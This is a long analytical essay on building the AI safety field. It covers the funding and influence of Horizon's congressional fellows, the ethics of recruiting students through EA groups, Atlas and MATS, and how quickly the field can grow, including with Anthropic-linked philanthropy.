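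- Fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that accuses Congress of failing to enforce its ethics rules for fellows.

The House ethics manual says that a fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsoring organization, directly or indirectly. But POGO notes that the House, unlike the Senate, doesn't require anyone to disclose what a fellow earns or who pays.

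These rules fit corporate funders better than foundations. If Microsoft paid for a fellow who worked on AI law, the conflict of interest would be obvious. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI, but it wants particular laws, and a rule about the interests of a "company or industry" doesn't clearly cover that.

The Senate's form also names Horizon, which pays the fellow, but not Horizon's donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came through two charities that manage accounts for other donors, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

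### Politico's investigation and the replies

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had effectively created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Senate leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators for AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

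Some critics objected to the fellows' presumed priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might pay attention to AI only once.

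Other critics objected to the source of the money. Tim Stretton of POGO said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", because Open Philanthropy had close ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement seemed designed to mask where the fellows came from.

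Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his investment to philanthropy. Heinrich's office said he made his own decisions and that senior staff supervised the fellow.

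The weakest charge is that the funders wanted to enrich AI companies. Moskovitz had promised to give away his profits, and a foundation worried about extinction has an obvious reason to want strict rules even if they cost its friends money. But sincere funders can still have a conflict of interest, and the personal ties were close enough that a careful office would have wanted to know about them.

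The criticism about openness was stronger. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document doesn't prove that anyone was rejected for their views. But the quoted wording is in tension with the claim that nobody screened for such beliefs. Zwetsloot also didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

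Like Horizon, other fellowship programmes used outside money. Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows through a science nonprofit. The US Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programmes for geologists, veterans and specialists in ageing. This makes Horizon look less sinister, though it could equally mean that Congress depends too much on staff paid by outsiders.

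### Did the fellows change policy?

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from autumn 2025, argues that Horizon's fellows influenced policy. Many effective altruists favour limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Horizon's own profiles of its fellows mention work on export controls. One fellow supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department office that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

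Some fellows clearly worked on policy that Horizon's funders cared about, but it is much harder to show that the policy would have been different without them. National security conservatives already wanted export controls, and an office that plans to write an AI bill has good reason to seek a fellow who knows about AI. Senator Rounds had a Horizon fellow in 2023 and has a TechCongress fellow working on AI in 2026, which suggests that his office wants AI expertise and takes it from whichever programme can supply it.

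The fellows' opinions also vary. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some are sceptical of effective altruism or export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Young's office said in 2023 that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Congress has not passed the licensing scheme that worried the critics in Politico's coverage.

Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks may have had more influence than its fellows. An adviser with a finished proposal can take it to dozens of offices in a few weeks, while a fellow works in one office and answers to its staff. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet,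 which RAND said was because the proposal was unfinished. RAND also said that funders could not influence its conclusions.

Horizon could test its fellows' influence better than outsiders can. Since most fellows get several offers, some offices make an offer and lose the fellow. Horizon could compare those offices' bills, letters and hearing questions with those of offices that got a fellow. This would be fairer than comparing Rounds with a senator who has never shown an interest in AI.

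Fellows probably improved the technical quality of some work and sped up some of it, but there is little evidence so far that they changed what any politician wanted.

### Inexperience

Horizon doesn't require previous policy experience, and three months of part-time training can't replace it. An experienced aide can correct a fellow's political mistakes. But if an office took a fellow because nobody there understood AI, it may have no one who can spot a technical mistake or notice when the fellow presents a disputed forecast as settled. Such an office should get a second opinion from someone paid by a different funder.

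Horizon has moved towards more experienced recruits. It sends junior fellows only to think tanks, and this year it added a senior level for people who typically have at least 12 years of work experience. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced professionals in federal offices for a year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026). Recruiting experienced people should reduce mistakes, and it also suits those who consider ten months a long wait.

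### Party politics and organized opposition

The criticism of 2023 came mostly from people who wanted more regulation of existing AI. By late 2025, the loudest critics wanted less regulation and had allies in the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of spending "propaganda money" to frighten the public. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy answered that it supported thoughtful, nonpartisan work on AI's risks and benefits. The poll is poor evidence for Sacks's claim because China and the United States differ in many ways unrelated to one foundation's grants.

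In March 2026 Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined Ben Buchanan, whom Georgetown University kept paying while he was a White House adviser. Open Philanthropy funded nearly all of the Georgetown centre where he had worked, but the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month.

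In September 2026 the Pentagon joined the attacks, posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the movement as an easy target because 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey. The article also reports fears that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules.

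The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which doesn't fit the picture of Horizon as a Democratic operation. In August 2026 Horizon also held a careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). This probably helps Horizon, but it may not protect its fellows. If party leaders treat effective altruism as an enemy, a Republican aide with Horizon on their CV will have to explain the connection, whatever they believe.

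Sacks also has conflicts of interest. The Revolving Door Project, in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), accuses him of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he is heavily invested. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of the three directors of a group campaigning against AI regulation were senior executives at Sacks's venture capital firm.

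Far more money goes into elections than into fellowships. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the November midterms, about six times what Horizon received in grants from 2022 to 2024. Not all of this spending is a reaction to AI safety groups. Anthropic is one of the donors, and the Campaign Legal Center compares the spending to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which had its own reasons to resist regulation. But a quiet, well-funded effort to place people in government is easy for opponents to attack, because outsiders can see its influence growing but can't check the motives behind it.

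Horizon could weaken that story by naming the donors behind the $14 million and publishing how it selects fellows. Congress could also hire more experts itself, as Moran is doing. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

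## Persuading people honestly

Horizon's critics wanted to know who was paying for its fellows and what the funders hoped to get in return. Students who accept a free dinner or a place at a summer camp have reason to ask the same questions. Many of them are under 20, and the people inviting them often believe that AI could kill everyone, so one more researcher seems enormously valuable to them. Organizers also tend to measure success by how many people change career, which doesn't show whether they persuaded those people fairly. In Hawking's *Bad omens in current community building* (2022), one organizer admits that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

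Recruiters can influence people in several ways:

- Informing means giving people the relevant facts and arguments, including the inconvenient ones. A reading group does this when it sets a sceptic's essay alongside a worried researcher's.
- Persuading means arguing for a conclusion with reasons the listener can examine. An organizer might tell a student over lunch that she should apply to MATS, and explain why.
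- Pressuring means making it costly to disagree. A group does this if it invites only the members who say they care about AI safety to its parties.
- Manipulating means influencing people in a way that works only if they don't notice it. An example is a friendly career chat in which the organizer is secretly following a sales script.

People disagree about how often recruiters slip into pressure or manipulation, but hardly anyone objects to informing or persuading. Many of the sharpest critics have been members of the EA movement or close to it.

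### Criticism from inside

*EA has a lying problem* (srconstantin, 2017) warned early on that misleading students at Stanford, Harvard or Oxford would be serious because they are tomorrow's leaders.

Theo Hawking had read much of LessWrong before university and should have been an easy recruit. But the local EA group offered walks with a committee member who would give career advice, which felt to Hawking like the approach of a student religious group. A friend at another university raised objections in the first session of an introductory course. The organizers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and went on to build on the claims he had disputed. Hawking also objected to organizers who read from scripts or recorded details of conversations in a contacts database without asking, many of whom didn't see why anyone would mind.

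Hawking blamed the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) goal of increasing the number of "highly engaged EAs" the groups produced, which would lead a busy organizer to favour people who agreed quickly over people who argued. EA's leaders had said they most needed people with skills in policy, management and setting priorities, but Hawking suspected that such people are slower to sign up.

James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, which ran free workshops for students, accepted most of Hawking's advice but not the diagnosis. James replied that most organizers had only a few hours a week and found it easier to talk to people who already agreed. James hadn't seen groups trying very hard to raise CEA's number, and told organizers, "It's not your job to make someone an EA".

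Either explanation would lead groups to neglect sceptics, and Hawking's evidence, a few friends' stories, isn't enough to tell which is right. Hawking also conceded that counting committed people makes more sense for AI safety than for other causes, since one person who does the research may be worth more than a hundred who only approve of it.

In 2023 Dave Banerjee, who had just resigned as president of Columbia's EA group, described the problem from an organizer's perspective in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. Three months after getting involved, Banerjee travelled at EA's expense to a conference in San Francisco and then a retreat, where almost everyone said that AI safety was the most important cause. Banerjee came home agreeing, won approval for saying so, and months later concluded, "I got duped".

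As president, Banerjee asked five students at the end of an introductory course which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. Banerjee encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

This clearly illustrates the most serious charge against the groups, that they advertised an open inquiry into how to do good but treated one answer as success. What Banerjee did next is stronger evidence for the charge than the students' answers, because if the purpose was inquiry, all five had done equally well. A reader pointed out that two out of five is poor evidence of groupthink, and Banerjee suspected that the post overstated facilitators' influence. Another reader, who had helped restart a group elsewhere, felt sure of getting money from CEA "as long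 as I lied" about prioritizing AI safety or existential risk.

Banerjee also argued that retreats wear down people's judgment, because attendees hear confident claims for days and have no time to check them. A reader who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality said its workshops had deliberately used the same intensity, but to teach ways of thinking and never a conclusion about AI.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied to Banerjee that he had felt similar social pressure himself. He thought groups could count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who had thought deeply and reached their own conclusions, and suggested AI safety should have its own movement. The head of CEA's university team defended retreats as a rare chance to think about big questions. She said CEA already put counter-arguments to organizers in interviews, and that one of its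 most common reasons for turning groups down was that the organizers agreed with ideas they didn't understand. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, a conference talk from the same year, warned organizers that too much zeal drives talented people away.

AI safety now has many groups of its own, as MacAskill wanted, and this answers much of the charge, because a student who joins Harvard's AI Safety Student Team knows what its organizers care about. EA groups still face it. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of Toronto's EA group, says in 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) that the club's stated aim was only to introduce ideas, but that it was hard to do this without implying that students ought to choose careers to match. She quit because she disliked feeling "instrumental". In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding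 EA*, hbesceli (2026) sees serious reasons to worry that the movement has become more ideological and less truth-seeking, and criticizes CEA's emphasis on growth.

### Free trips and paid organizers

Hawking was writing when funding for EA causes had suddenly grown. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged billions of dollars to them. His Future Fund gave away more than $130 million in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt that November, and a court later convicted him of fraud.

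Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, recalled a time when effective altruists felt uncomfortable eating in expensive restaurants. By April 2022, their groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners, retreats and transatlantic flights. Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile. But a first-year student who could get free travel and a paid role by starting a group had little reason to examine the movement's central claims. Several organizers told Rosenfeld that they weren't convinced but took part for the money, and some people discussed, perhaps jokingly, "pretending" to be effective altruists for a free trip.

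Some readers defended the spending. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger recalled that EA's earlier thrift had made him doubt that people took their ideals seriously, because they wouldn't pay for things that were plainly worth the money. Ben West, who had hiring experience, found that candidates asked why such important work paid so little more often than they asked why it paid so much. Pay also helps students who would otherwise need another job, as CEA's university lead did in college.

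These are good replies to the complaint that the spending looked bad, but they don't address how it affects people's judgment. That depends on whether the money comes with conditions. Hawking thought free pizza at a discussion group was fine, but he thought something had gone wrong if people had to say AI safety was a big deal to get respect and friends. An organizer's stipend is harder to defend than the pizza, because an organizer who stops believing in the importance of AI safety may have to give up the stipend.

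### The Atlas Fellowship

Some of the most criticized spending was on teenagers. In 2022, the Atlas Fellowship offered about 100 of them $50,000 scholarships and a free summer programme (*High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*). Open Philanthropy's *Atlas Fellowship* lists three grants totalling $8.8 million, and the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry lists another $5 million from FTX's Future Fund. According to Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), 111 fellows from 18 countries took part in 2022. The programme was open to students aged 13 to 19.

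Atlas presented itself as a programme for curious students who wanted to understand the world and change it. Open Philanthropy described its $5 million grant as part of its work to grow the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks. Both descriptions were public, and Atlas's site named the funder and mentioned risks from advanced AI. But few 16-year-olds read a foundation's grants database, so Atlas should have stated the funder's purpose on the application form.

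A forum post, *Atlas Fellowship*, asked why 100 high-school students needed $50,000 each. Its author, whom Atlas had rejected, put the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow and suggested that a scholarship half as large might attract 80 to 90% of the same applicants. The author had attended SPARC and thought that SPARC and ESPR already attracted talented teenagers without such scholarships.

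Parts of the post were careless. It repeated a rumour about a $10,000 coffee table. The table seems to have cost about $2,200, and another organization bought it from Atlas. Fellows replied that the scholarship would let them take a gap year or avoid debt. In a poll by Atlas, only 7 of the 50 to 60 fellows who answered said their parents were paying for everything. However, fellows who hoped for more money had a reason to say they needed it.

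One fellow, who later worked for Atlas, argued that the scholarship did some good even among applicants who didn't win. Applicants had to analyse an essay on AI risk and build a counter-argument, and the $50,000 prize made them take it seriously. Asking for a counter-argument was a good way to encourage independent thought. But it is less comfortable that a funder with a view on AI risk could use a large prize to get thousands of teenagers to study the subject.

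Fellows remember the summer differently. Evan Osgood told 34th Street Magazine that a session with alignment researchers convinced him the problem was serious, and he now studies attacks on language models. A fellow the magazine calls Alice says that three men challenged her feminist beliefs during the programme. She says that on the last night an instructor took her away from a party to argue that biology might explain why men do better in rational activities. He set a timer and told her she could leave when it went off, and by then she was crying.

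This is one person's account, and the argument was not about AI. But a teenager far from home may find it very hard to walk away from a staff member, even one who says, as Alice recalls, that there is "no pressure to stay".

Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 in 2023 and announced its closure that November. Its co-founder said that funders were unlikely to pay for a larger programme, that Atlas had achieved less than he had hoped, and that he and other staff wanted to work on AI safety. He mentioned no doubts about recruiting teenagers.

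Other programmes still recruit people of that age. A listing for the *Non-trivial Fellowship* advertises 100 awards of $2,000, with a January 2027 deadline. Samuel Ratnam, who attended both Atlas and Non-trivial, told 34th Street Magazine that Non-trivial's worksheets feel like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that he tried to win others over when he returned as a facilitator. His comment deserves some weight because he didn't reject the ideas and now does alignment research.

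### Reporters look at Stanford

After FTX collapsed, journalists took more interest in the movement. Huet's *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (March 2023) covered its funding, living arrangements, zealotry and alleged abuse. In July, the Washington Post reported on recruitment at Stanford, and the Anchorage Daily News also ran the article, as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

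Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start Stanford's AI safety group, emailed students about a seminar that counted for course credit. He wrote that aligned AI could bring a world without disease or poverty, while failure could mean human extinction, and he offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to the introduction. He didn't mention EA. In a blog post announcing the group, he said it would recruit students broadly, "funnel" the most promising of them onwards, and avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors".

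The email was frank about the stakes, and the plan was public. Leaving EA out of a short email seems forgivable, provided someone tells students at the first meeting who is paying. Avoiding the professors is harder to justify. Mukobi wanted to protect the group's reputation, but those professors were among the people best able to tell students what was wrong with the argument. Students did have at least one critic nearby in Paul Edwards, who helped found a Stanford initiative on existential risk and told the Post that AI taking over enough computers to end humanity was "not happening".

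The Post also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent and would pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year. An employee replied in *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that the total covered eight years of AI spending, of which less than 5% went to student activities. Only a student who took a gap year to organize full time in an expensive city might get $80,000. The employee put a typical group's yearly spending on food, books, software and a retreat at about $7,500. The reply corrects a misleading impression, but 5% of half a billion dollars is still $25 million, and Banerjee called the pay for running Columbia's group "an outrageous amount of money".

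### Warnings, urgency and gratitude

Recruiters can reasonably argue that if AI really might kill everyone, telling students so is no more manipulative than a doctor giving a patient a bad diagnosis, even if it frightens them. Bland invitations can mislead people too. The Harvard and MIT groups attracted students by presenting alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, and someone who joined for that reason may not have realized how much the organizers hoped to influence her career.

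A good doctor explains how certain a diagnosis is and doesn't mind if the patient gets a second opinion. An organizer who warns students of extinction without mentioning how much experts disagree leaves out something they need to know.

Another defence, which 34th Street Magazine reports as the view among EA's members, is that anything resembling indoctrination comes from an urgent need for young talent. This explains why recruiters apply pressure, but it is a poor excuse. The more important the work is, the more it needs people who will notice when it is going wrong, and pressure tends to drive those people away. It can also hurt the recruits who stay. Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's EA club, says that many people in EA have mental health problems because they think the world is ending and nobody around them agrees.

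Recruiters can also point out that most recruits who describe the experience are grateful. An Atlas fellow called the summer programme "among the most valuable 10 days of my life", and people such as Nanda and Kidd credit similar events with shaping their careers. But Atlas chose that quotation for its own website, and most people who talk about how they entered the field have stayed in it.

Their gratitude is also weak evidence that the methods were fair. Someone who now believes AI safety is the world's most important problem will be glad to have found it, even if the recruiter used tricks. A better survey would cover everyone who came to a first meeting and include a question about whether anyone had misled or rushed them. Hawking suggested offering course dropouts pizza in exchange for feedback.

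Without such a survey, organizers have to rely on chance remarks. At a Cambridge freshers' fair, people at another stall overheard about ten groups of three students saying that EA was a cult. That is only 1 to 2% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed, but others may have thought the same without saying so. One of Hawking's readers replied that a few 18-year-olds' snap judgments shouldn't count for much. That is a fair point about EA's merits, but recruiters still need to know how they come across to students that age.

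### Keeping the message intact

Even honest recruiters can spread false ideas if they simplify too much. CEA's fidelity argument, from the 2010s, was that people should spread complicated ideas through long conversations and courses, which preserve the details, and be wary of slogans and short news stories. Each person who hears a simplified version is likely to pass on an even simpler one. If every retelling kept 80% of the content, only about half would be left after three retellings.

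When Hawking first asked about EA at university, some people confidently said it was a scheme to trick students into signing away their future income. They had probably heard a garbled account of the EA pledge to give away 10% of one's earnings.

Warnings about AI get distorted too. According to 34th Street Magazine, a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that even sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6% chance that, by 2100, either AI would wipe out more than half of humanity or average happiness around the world would fall below 4 out of 10. Hassan explained the result as a game in which you guess a number from 1 to 13 and, if it matches Hassan's, "I kill half of everybody". This version left out the happiness outcome and assigned the whole probability to mass death.

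High-fidelity methods such as long courses are slow and reach few people. Since ChatGPT, many people hear about AI risk from the news or social media whatever recruiters do, and if recruiters avoid those channels, there may be nobody to correct the worst versions of the arguments. A course can also present one side of an argument accurately and leave out the other. It is unclear how much distortion recruiters cause, and Hawking called for research on this in 2022.

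### Tests an organizer can use

A recruiter can start by asking whether recruits would object if they saw the plan. Hawking suggests avoiding anything that many people would find creepy if they knew about it, and checking new ideas with friends outside the movement, since organizers get used to their own habits. By this test, organizers can take notes on students in order to introduce them to the right people if they ask permission, but they can't keep notes in secret. Mukobi's group did well to publish its plan, and Atlas could have done better by adding a sentence to its application form.

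Organizers should also check whether a course really teaches the counter-arguments. One sceptical essay on the reading list won't help much if nobody takes it seriously. In Banerjee's admittedly exaggerated summary of the typical EA course, students get one week for their own opinions, and the facilitator lectures anyone who disagrees. An organizer who can't answer an objection should say so and come back to it the next week. Banerjee would also like experienced members to ask newcomers who agree with them why they do. A course could end with everyone writing the best case against working on AI safety, and its organizers could count a student who finds that case convincing as a success.

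People who have already joined should be able to leave without losing their friends or their home. Ratnam lives in an AI safety group house, which may be pleasant, but you can lose a lot by changing your mind if your housemates, employer and funder all share the belief you are giving up. Banerjee still planned to spend time with Columbia's other organizers after resigning, but a reader who had left another group for similar reasons was "basically fully estranged" from it and missed the people.

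Organizers can make leaving easier by keeping housing separate from jobs and grants, not asking anyone for a career decision during a retreat, and giving people time to read opposing arguments. CEA's university lead encourages people to keep a community outside EA that will challenge the ideas they bring back. Organizers should also keep inviting people to dinners after they decide against AI safety.

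## How fast the field should grow

Even honest recruiters can bring people in faster than a field can train them. Suppose a field grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves. People in their first year then make up g/(1+g) of the field. Three years ago the field was smaller by a factor of (1+g)³, so people with at least three years' experience make up 1/(1+g)³ of it today. In the table, those people are seniors and everyone else is a junior.

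| Annual growth | In their first year | Seniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 51% | 1 |
| 40% | 29% | 36% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 12.5% | 7 |

McAleese's headcounts imply annual growth of between 20% and 30% for technical researchers and about 40% for the whole field. Over the period they cover, that means one to two juniors per senior, which sounds manageable. The fivefold growth in non-technical staff would mean four juniors per senior, though part of the increase came from a more thorough search.

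The model leaves out departures, which make the field less experienced. If 10% of people leave each year and are replaced, a field growing at 25% ends up with about the same mix of experience as one growing at 40% that loses nobody. It also leaves out fellows, who need supervision but mostly aren't on anyone's staff. A field of 1,500 people growing at 40% has about 550 seniors, and this year's fellows amount to roughly 575 full-time equivalents, which adds about one trainee per senior.

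Other omissions make the picture look worse than it is. An experienced engineer or official who joins from another field counts as a junior here but may need only a few weeks of guidance. AI models can also do some of the teaching, such as explaining papers and debugging code at any hour. It is less clear that they can teach good judgment about which problems matter.

### Reasons to hurry

*About me and Manifund* estimates that the world spent about a thousand times as much on frontier AI as on AI safety in 2025, and that frontier spending grows two- to fivefold a year. Safety spending would have to at least double every year to keep the same ratio. If staff also doubled every year, only one in eight would be senior. But a constant ratio isn't obviously the right goal, because much of the industry's money goes on computing and applications, and a safety method that works on one copy of a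 model works on all of them.

A better argument for speed is that a few researchers may do most of the valuable work. One person at MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows in a cohort account for most of its impact. Selectors can't reliably identify these fellows in advance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A programme that tries out many people will therefore find some good ones whom a smaller programme would have turned away. This supports offering many short trials, but the field doesn't have to employ everyone who completes one.

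People who expect short timelines also have less reason to worry about a slow decline in standards. MATS argued in 2023 that rapid growth is riskier if timelines are long, because the field would then have time for slower, more careful research. But if timelines are short, the growth would have to come mostly from people who are already skilled.

### Money from Anthropic's shareholders

Faster growth may soon be much easier to pay for. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and its founders and staff have promised to give a lot of their shares away. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of money:

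- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has not announced when the fund will start giving.
- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and Anthropic's matching contributions would add about $53 billion, both at a price of $95 a share. Most holders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

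Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare are hoping for a share. But even a small share would be large for this field. If a tenth of the employees' pledges and the matching shares went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $700 million a year at the 23 November price. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per person per year, that would pay for 2,800 people, about two and a half times McAleese's count of the field in 2025.

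Spending the money well also requires skilled grantmakers. AsiaOne quotes the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient Giving and Longview among the organizations ready to advise the new donors, but the field has only a few dozen grantmakers. More would probably help. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who works there, thought the value of each dollar stayed about the same. This is some evidence that good projects had been going unfunded, although he was judging his own team's work.

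Hiring thousands of people on the strength of these pledges would be a mistake. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, and much of the money could sit for years in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing it on. When FTX collapsed in 2022, some people who had left their jobs expecting its grants had to compete for much less money. Funders can prepare more safely by training grantmakers now, since the field could use them anyway, and by waiting until donors have sold their shares before committing to large permanent staffs.

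### Reasons for restraint

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, modelled a movement that grows until it reaches some natural size. An extra recruit brings all the later growth forward a little, so:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

In one example, a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will end up with 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it a day ahead of schedule. That day is worth 90,000 days of work, or about 25 years per recruit. If the movement will instead stop growing at 20,000, each recruit is worth only about two and a half years of work.

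The same model shows how haste can backfire. Suppose the movement is heading for a million members, and a controversial stunt attracts 300 people but permanently puts off 1% of those who would have joined. The stunt puts growth a month ahead of schedule but leaves the movement with 10,000 fewer members in the end. Over the twenty years after growth stops, the movement loses more than twice as much work as it gained from the stunt. People who expect AI to take over most research within a few years won't count on those twenty years, so they may still prefer the stunt.

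In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value. The best community may consist of the people who are very well placed to contribute and few others.

Growth can also lower the quality of the work. Kidd has argued that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, because mentors know things they can't easily write down. Good mentors are scarce. With seven juniors for each senior, most newcomers would learn from people who were new themselves.

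Newcomers who do get a mentor may adopt that person's opinions without examining them. MATS responded to this criticism in 2023 by saying it tells fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should understand their mentor's view of the problem without having to accept it. Its seminars included opposing views, and it housed fellows with people from other research groups. One month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a plan describing a specific danger from AI and how the project would reduce it.

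The plan seems the most useful of these measures, because it requires fellows to give a reason for their work. But a fellow can write a plausible justification for almost any project a mentor has proposed, and the only result MATS reported was that several fellows had switched mentors. One participant estimated that a third to a half of the projects in a later cohort were on mechanistic interpretability, and worried that strong engineers were following senior researchers into a topic they couldn't evaluate for themselves. MATS has since moved away from that concentration.

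Another worry is that money and prestige attract people who care little about the problem. One critic of rapid growth would help anyone who already wants to work on AI safety, whatever their skill, but opposes using rewards to draw in people who don't. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because some people who care about the problem won't work on it until the field is respectable and pays a normal salary.

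*The funding conversation we left unfinished*, from December 2025, describes how sudden wealth changed the mood of effective altruism in 2022 and considers what Anthropic's money might do. MATS said in 2023 that it deliberately made itself less attractive than industry by paying less than its typical fellow could earn from an internship and by requiring applicants to think seriously about safety. This probably deterred people who only wanted money, but it does less to deter people who want a line on their CV. In an optional survey of 123 alumni, summarized in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, respondents most often credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV, ahead of skills.

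Even capable newcomers may crowd into easier problems. In *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), Oliver Habryka tells a parable about a scientist whose new theory attracts many researchers. Some produce flashy results on easier related problems, others copy them for the rewards, and nobody thinks it is their job to object. Twenty years later, the original problems remain unsolved and most of the early scientists have left for industry.

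Something similar could happen in AI safety without anyone acting in bad faith. One MATS mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, because a fellow's career benefits most from a finished project that others can easily assess. Another researcher replied that most senior people already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs people to run experiments. That argument depends on the existing ideas being good enough, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

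Habryka's larger worry is about who decides what the field stands for. *Value of movement growth*, on the EA Forum, warns that a rapid influx of people with particular interests can gradually reorient a whole movement. Habryka argues that anyone who plans to gather power for a good cause should first work out how to defend it from corruption and adversaries. He doubts that AI safety, effective altruism or LessWrong has done this, and admits that he sometimes considers quitting. He guesses that more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs, and thinks the labs' incentives therefore shape how hard the field thinks alignment is. He suspects that many small groups, each thinking about AI independently, might achieve less but would be harder to capture all at once.

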